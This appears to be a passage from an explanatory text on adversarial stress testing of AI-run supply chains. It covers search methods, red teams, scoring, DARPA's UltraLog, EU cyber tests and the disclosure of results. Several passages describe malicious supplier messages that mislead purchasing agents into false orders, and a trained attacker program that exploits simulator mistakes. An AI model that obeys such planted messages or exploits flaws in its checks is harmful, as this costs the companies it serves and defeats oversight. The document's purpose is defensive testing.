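The search program treats the simulator as a black box, so the tester doesn't have to give it the simulator's inner workings. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) states the aim as finding the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. If pₜ is the probability of the disturbance at step t, given what has already happened, the program tries to

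maximise p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T, among runs that end in failure

A run that ends safely can still guide the search. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes the standard scoring method, in which the search program loses more points the further such a run was from failure. For two aircraft, the measure could be the distance between them, and for a factory it could be the lowest number of days' stock during the run.

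*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that the method found several kinds of near mid-air collision in a prototype of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and that the findings contributed to the system's certification. The researchers also compared ACAS X with the older system, TCAS. A company could likewise look for disruptions that its purchasing agent handles worse than the human buyer did. In tests on self-driving cars, *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error, was more efficient than a tree search and found failures that were more likely to occur.

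But when someone is choosing the disturbances, the most likely failure is the wrong one to search for. Suppose a storm during a holiday rush has a one in 1,000 chance of happening and would cost a company $1 million. Two warehouses closing on the same day while the stock record is frozen has a one in a billion chance of happening by accident and would cost $50 million. Adaptive stress testing ranks the storm higher. The flight-management study also tested a score that weighs severity as well as likelihood, but multiplying the two would still rank the storm higher, with an expected loss of $1,000 against five cents. Neither ranking suits an attacker who can arrange the second event, because how rarely it happens by accident doesn't matter to them.

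To search for attacks, the tester should therefore replace the likelihood of the attacker's actions with a budget. If a is an attack and B is the attack budget, the search should

maximise expected loss(a), among attacks with cost(a) ≤ B

Weather, breakdowns and honest customers keep their ordinary probabilities, because the attacker doesn't choose them.

### Trained attackers and human red teams

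A tester can also train a program to attack. The program learns a rule for responding to what it observes, rather than following a fixed list of targets. For example, it might wait until orders move to the back-up supplier and then delay that supplier's trucks. The Wolfpack attack on video-game teams showed that a learned attacker can do more damage than a random one.

Training an attacking program takes many simulated runs, and the tester has to specify which actions are possible. A program that can only close sites will never try a false invoice, even if that would do more damage. The program may also learn to exploit a mistake in the simulation, like the missing shipping step in Dhar's model, so a person should check that each damaging attack would make sense in a real warehouse. If the program finds no damaging attacks, the defence may be good or the training may have failed. Training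 several programs from different starting points helps to distinguish between these explanations.

People are better at noticing actions that nobody put on the list. A red team is a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, developed a method for such teams in the mid-1990s and found that their assessments cost less and help more while a system is still being designed. Sandia's *IDART FactSheet* describes attackers by their knowledge, access, resources, motivation and tolerance of risk. For example, fear of prison might deter an employee, but not a foreign saboteur, from the most damaging attack.

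Red teams need skilled people, time and access to the system. They can try far fewer attacks than a program can, and another team might find different ones. A sensible approach is to have people list the actions an attacker could take, and then have a program search for the most damaging targets and timing.

Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks makes it look stronger than it would be against attackers who adapt to it. NIST therefore wants security tests to keep changing, and sees value in contests in which people attack real models and defences.

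### A paired comparison

A large loss after a chosen attack doesn't prove that choosing made the difference. The week may have been a bad one anyway, or the agents may have ordered badly. To find out, the tester can run the same system twice under the same conditions, once with chosen disruptions and once with random ones:

1. She fixes the version of the system, the attack budget and a list of random seeds. A seed is the starting number that determines a simulator's random draws, so the same seed produces the same customers and breakdowns.
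2. For each seed, she runs the system with the chosen attack and again with random disruptions of the same number, size and length.
3. She subtracts the second loss from the first, and averages the differences over all the seeds.

If dᵢ is the difference for seed i, n is the number of seeds and s is the standard deviation of the differences, then

gap = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) ÷ n

standard error = s ÷ √n

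A third run of each seed without any disruption shows how much of the loss would have happened anyway.

Pairing saves runs because a bad week raises the loss in both arms and cancels out. Suppose that losses have a standard deviation of $400,000 in each arm and that the chosen attack costs $200,000 more than random disruptions on average. For an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs roughly:

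| Correlation between the two losses for each seed | Pairs of runs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15 |
| 0.2 | 52 |
| 0 (no benefit from pairing) | 64 |

Language-model agents move the test towards the lower rows, because the seed controls the simulated customers but may not control the model's answers. The simulator should also use separate random draws for customers, breakdowns and deliveries. Otherwise, one extra order in the attacked run can shift every later draw, so that the two runs no longer have the same customers.

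The tester should measure an attack on new seeds, because reusing the seeds she searched on can overstate the damage in two ways. If she tries 100 equally damaging attacks once each, the highest loss will be about $1 million above the average by luck alone, given the same $400,000 standard deviation. Searching on known seeds also lets the program time an attack to match a jump in demand from earlier runs, which no attacker could know about in advance.

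A better score after the company changes its defence may also only mean that the next attack was easier, as Grace, Wendiggensen and Caldwell point out in a talk on testing defensive agents. Their solution is to record an attack and replay it to the defending agent at the original speed, which also takes far fewer resources than a new attack. However, a recording can't adapt to the defence's responses, so a company that improves its score on replays still needs to test its defence against a new attacker.

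### Five scores

The table defines five scores and gives invented results for the company with 20 sites. In the example, the company has the budget to secure two sites and spends it on the expensive pair.

| Score | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Worst loss found | The highest average loss from any attack tried within the budget | $100 million |
| Gap over random loss | That loss minus the average loss from random disruptions of the same size | $94.5 million |
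| Attacker's cost | The money, time and access that the attack requires | $40,000, six weeks and two stolen passwords |
| Time to detect | The time from the attacker's first action until the company recognises an attack | Within seven days in six runs of ten, never in the other four |
| Loss after the defence changes | The worst loss that a new search finds once the company has improved its defence | $60 million |

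The gap between losses from an attacker and losses from random disruptions shows how much a conventional test would miss, but a company with a small gap can be worse off than one with a large gap. A company that loses $90 million to random disruptions and $100 million to an attacker has a gap of only $10 million, but both losses are serious.

The average time to detect an attack can mislead. If a company detects six of ten attacks, in four days on average, a report of "four days" leaves out the four it never noticed. The tester should report the share of attacks detected by certain dates, along with the number of false alarms in runs without an attack. The false alarm count is needed because an agent that raises an alarm every morning would detect every attack within a day.

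The last score requires a new search because attackers can change their method. After the company secures its two sites, replaying the original attack might cost the company only $5 million. In the example, the new search found that falsifying the stock records at those sites would still cost it $60 million. Both searches should have the same computing time, or the second loss may look smaller only because the tester searched less.

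The worst loss a search finds is a lower bound on the worst-case loss in the simulation, since a better search might find something worse. Exact optimisation can close this gap, but usually only for a simplified model. Testers can check a search by planting weaknesses whose effects they already know. If the search misses four out of ten, a low score is weak evidence that the supply chain can withstand attacks. Testers can also repeat the search from different starting points. If five searches find five different worst attacks, there are probably others that none of them found.

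### UltraLog's goals and its measurements

DARPA, the US military's research agency, planned unusually ambitious tests of this kind. Its UltraLog programme, which also funded Thadakamalla and colleagues' network experiments, was to build a logistics system run by more than 1,000 software agents. *Ultra Log* (2000), DARPA's call for proposals, set the goal that the system lose no more than 20% of its capabilities and 30% of its performance with up to 45% of its information infrastructure gone. The system had to meet this goal under deliberate attack, over a period representing 180 days of war.

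DARPA wanted red teams separate from the developers to attack the system repeatedly as it grew, using both simulated physical strikes and attacks on its computers. It was also willing to fund hostile agents that would infiltrate the system and disrupt it. These would have tested how the system handled compromised agents as well as lost machines.

*A Framework to Control Emergent Survivability of Multi Agent Systems* (Helsinger, Kleinmann and Brinn, 2004) shows what the programme measured. The stresses were lost hardware, surges in legitimate work, and attempts to get round security. The programme scored capability by whether transport and supply plans were complete and correct, whether data stayed confidential, and whether the system recorded what users did. It measured performance by how long the system took to compute a plan and show it to a user.

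The programme combined these measures into one overall score, with a weight of 58% for capability and 42% for performance. Within capability, planning counted for 71% and confidentiality and accountability for 29%. If an attacker defeated confidentiality and accountability completely but left everything else alone, the overall score would fall by only

0.58 × 0.29 = 17%

Capability by itself would fall by 29%, well past DARPA's limit of 20%. The overall score helps compare versions of the system, but a tester should also report its parts.

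By 2004, the prototype had reached the size DARPA wanted, with 1,092 agents on more than 85 machines producing logistics plans of over 250,000 elements. Helsinger and colleagues don't report losses from red-team attacks, so their figures don't show whether it met the 20% and 30% limits. Carrico and Greaves (2007), in *Agent Applications in Defense Logistics*, describe the underlying software's later demonstrations and commercial use, which is evidence that people found it useful but not that it could survive an attack.

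The goal also doesn't specify which 45% of the infrastructure is lost. There are about 2 × 10²⁴ ways to lose 38 of 85 machines, so a red team looking for the worst combination would have needed a guided search.

*Darpa's Crisis Code* reports that after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, a former programmer on the project argued that software designed to survive a bombing should handle a flood similarly. DARPA had stopped funding the project by then. The argument is plausible for lost computers, since the system has to manage without them whatever destroyed them. It is weaker for a flood's other effects, such as closed roads and sudden demand in places that nobody planned to supply.

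The military's interest in the problem has returned. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that senior US defence officials want to use AI to keep supplies moving under attack. These officials would learn more from UltraLog's successors if measured losses were published alongside the goals.

### Questionnaires and live attacks

European regulators use two different kinds of cyber test. The first is done mostly on paper. The *Handbook for Cyber Stress Tests* (2025), written for national authorities by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes a questionnaire that each organisation fills in by itself. A hospital might first explain how it would stop a malicious email, then assume those measures failed and estimate the risk to patient data. At the second stage, the attacker tries to infect other computers, and the hospital estimates how quickly it would detect this and restore its systems. At the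 third, the attacker tries to reach medical devices.

Assuming that prevention fails avoids any argument about how likely the attack is. A company could test a purchasing agent the same way. It could explain how it filters suppliers' messages, then assume that a malicious one got through, that the agent placed a false order, and that nobody noticed for a month.

Companies may answer a questionnaire with guesses. In the European Central Bank's 2024 test, 109 banks described how they would respond if an attack compromised their core system, and 28 of them also had to carry out a recovery and prove that it worked. A supply chain regulator could combine the two in the same way, since a company that has never rebuilt its stock records from a backup probably doesn't know how long it takes. The attack in a questionnaire also follows a script, so it can't change to exploit a weak answer.

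The second kind of test is a controlled attack. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, financial firms selected by supervisors must undergo threat-led penetration tests at least every three years. The testers study the methods of real attackers who might target the firm, then use those methods against its live systems without warning the staff who defend them. This tests directly whether anyone notices the attack, instead of relying on the firm's answers to a questionnaire.

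A controlled attack on one firm reveals little about weaknesses it shares with others. ENISA notes that testing many companies can show that too many of them rely on the same supplier. For autonomous supply chains, a regulator might therefore use questionnaires to find out which AI models, booking systems and warehouses many companies share, and run controlled attacks only on those.

### Safety limits on live tests

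A red team that attacks a working supply chain could spoil food or leave a hospital without supplies. Testers therefore stop early, so they don't see the full loss. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, funds red teams that imitate realistic attackers during major military exercises. SOFREP reports that, according to one of the office's annual reports, testers rarely let these drills run their full course because they want to avoid severe disruption. When they did allow real effects, the results included leaks of friendly forces' positions to the opposing side.

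A company can avoid part of this problem by splitting the test into a live part and a simulated part. In the live part, the red team tests whether it can make a purchasing agent place a false order with a dummy supplier, and the ordering system blocks the order just before it leaves the company. The tester then enters the order in a simulation to estimate the damage, though the estimate is only as accurate as the simulation.

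Even then, the red team needs a spending cap, a list of systems it may not touch, and a person who can stop the test at any time. If one of these limits cuts an attack short, the tester should record the attack as unfinished, because counting it as a successful defence would credit the company for a restriction on the red team.

### Defences that fit only the known attacks

A company that tunes its defence against the same attacks every year will eventually do well on them, whether or not it has become safer. Suppose it has 40 test attacks, ten each of phantom orders, false stock records, misleading messages and delayed deliveries. If it tunes the defence on 30 chosen at random and tests it on the other ten, the test is too easy, because almost all of the ten will be similar to attacks used in the tuning.

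It is better to leave a whole type of attack out of the tuning. The company can tune its defence on phantom orders, false records and misleading messages, test it on delayed deliveries, and then repeat this with each of the other types left out in turn. If losses are $2 million for familiar types and $9 million for the type left out, the $9 million is a better guide to how the company would fare against a new type of attack. Even that figure is probably too low, because the tester had thought of all four types.

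### Who should see the results

A good search produces a list of the best ways to attack the company. ENISA advises authorities not to share one organisation's results with others, and to be careful even with anonymous summaries, because attackers could use them. The company should also keep the results out of any records its agents can search. Otherwise, an attacker who misleads a purchasing agent could ask it which two warehouses matter most.

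Too much secrecy also causes problems. If the expensive pair consists of two suppliers, they can't protect themselves until someone tells them. Other companies that use the same ordering software may have the same weakness. Outsiders can't check a claim that a system is secure if they never see how the company tested it.

Suppose publishing a weakness would lead other firms to take precautions that cut the loss in an attack from $100 million to $20 million. Publication would then reduce the expected loss unless it made the attack more than five times as likely. Nobody can reliably estimate beforehand how much more likely publication would make an attack, but the company can limit the increase by fixing the weakness first, warning the affected suppliers privately, and leaving the names of sites out of the published version. It can usually publish its method, attack budget and overall scores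 much sooner than the weakness itself, since these help other testers more than they help an attacker.

What regulators do with test results affects how much they learn. ENISA warns that companies facing sanctions may avoid testing themselves fully, while voluntary tests may produce incomplete data. In a Belgian test of energy companies, operators were sometimes reluctant to share detailed security plans even with the authority. Companies will probably report fewer weaknesses if a regulator punishes them for every one they find. Punishing them instead for leaving a known weakness unrepaired would give them less reason to stop looking.
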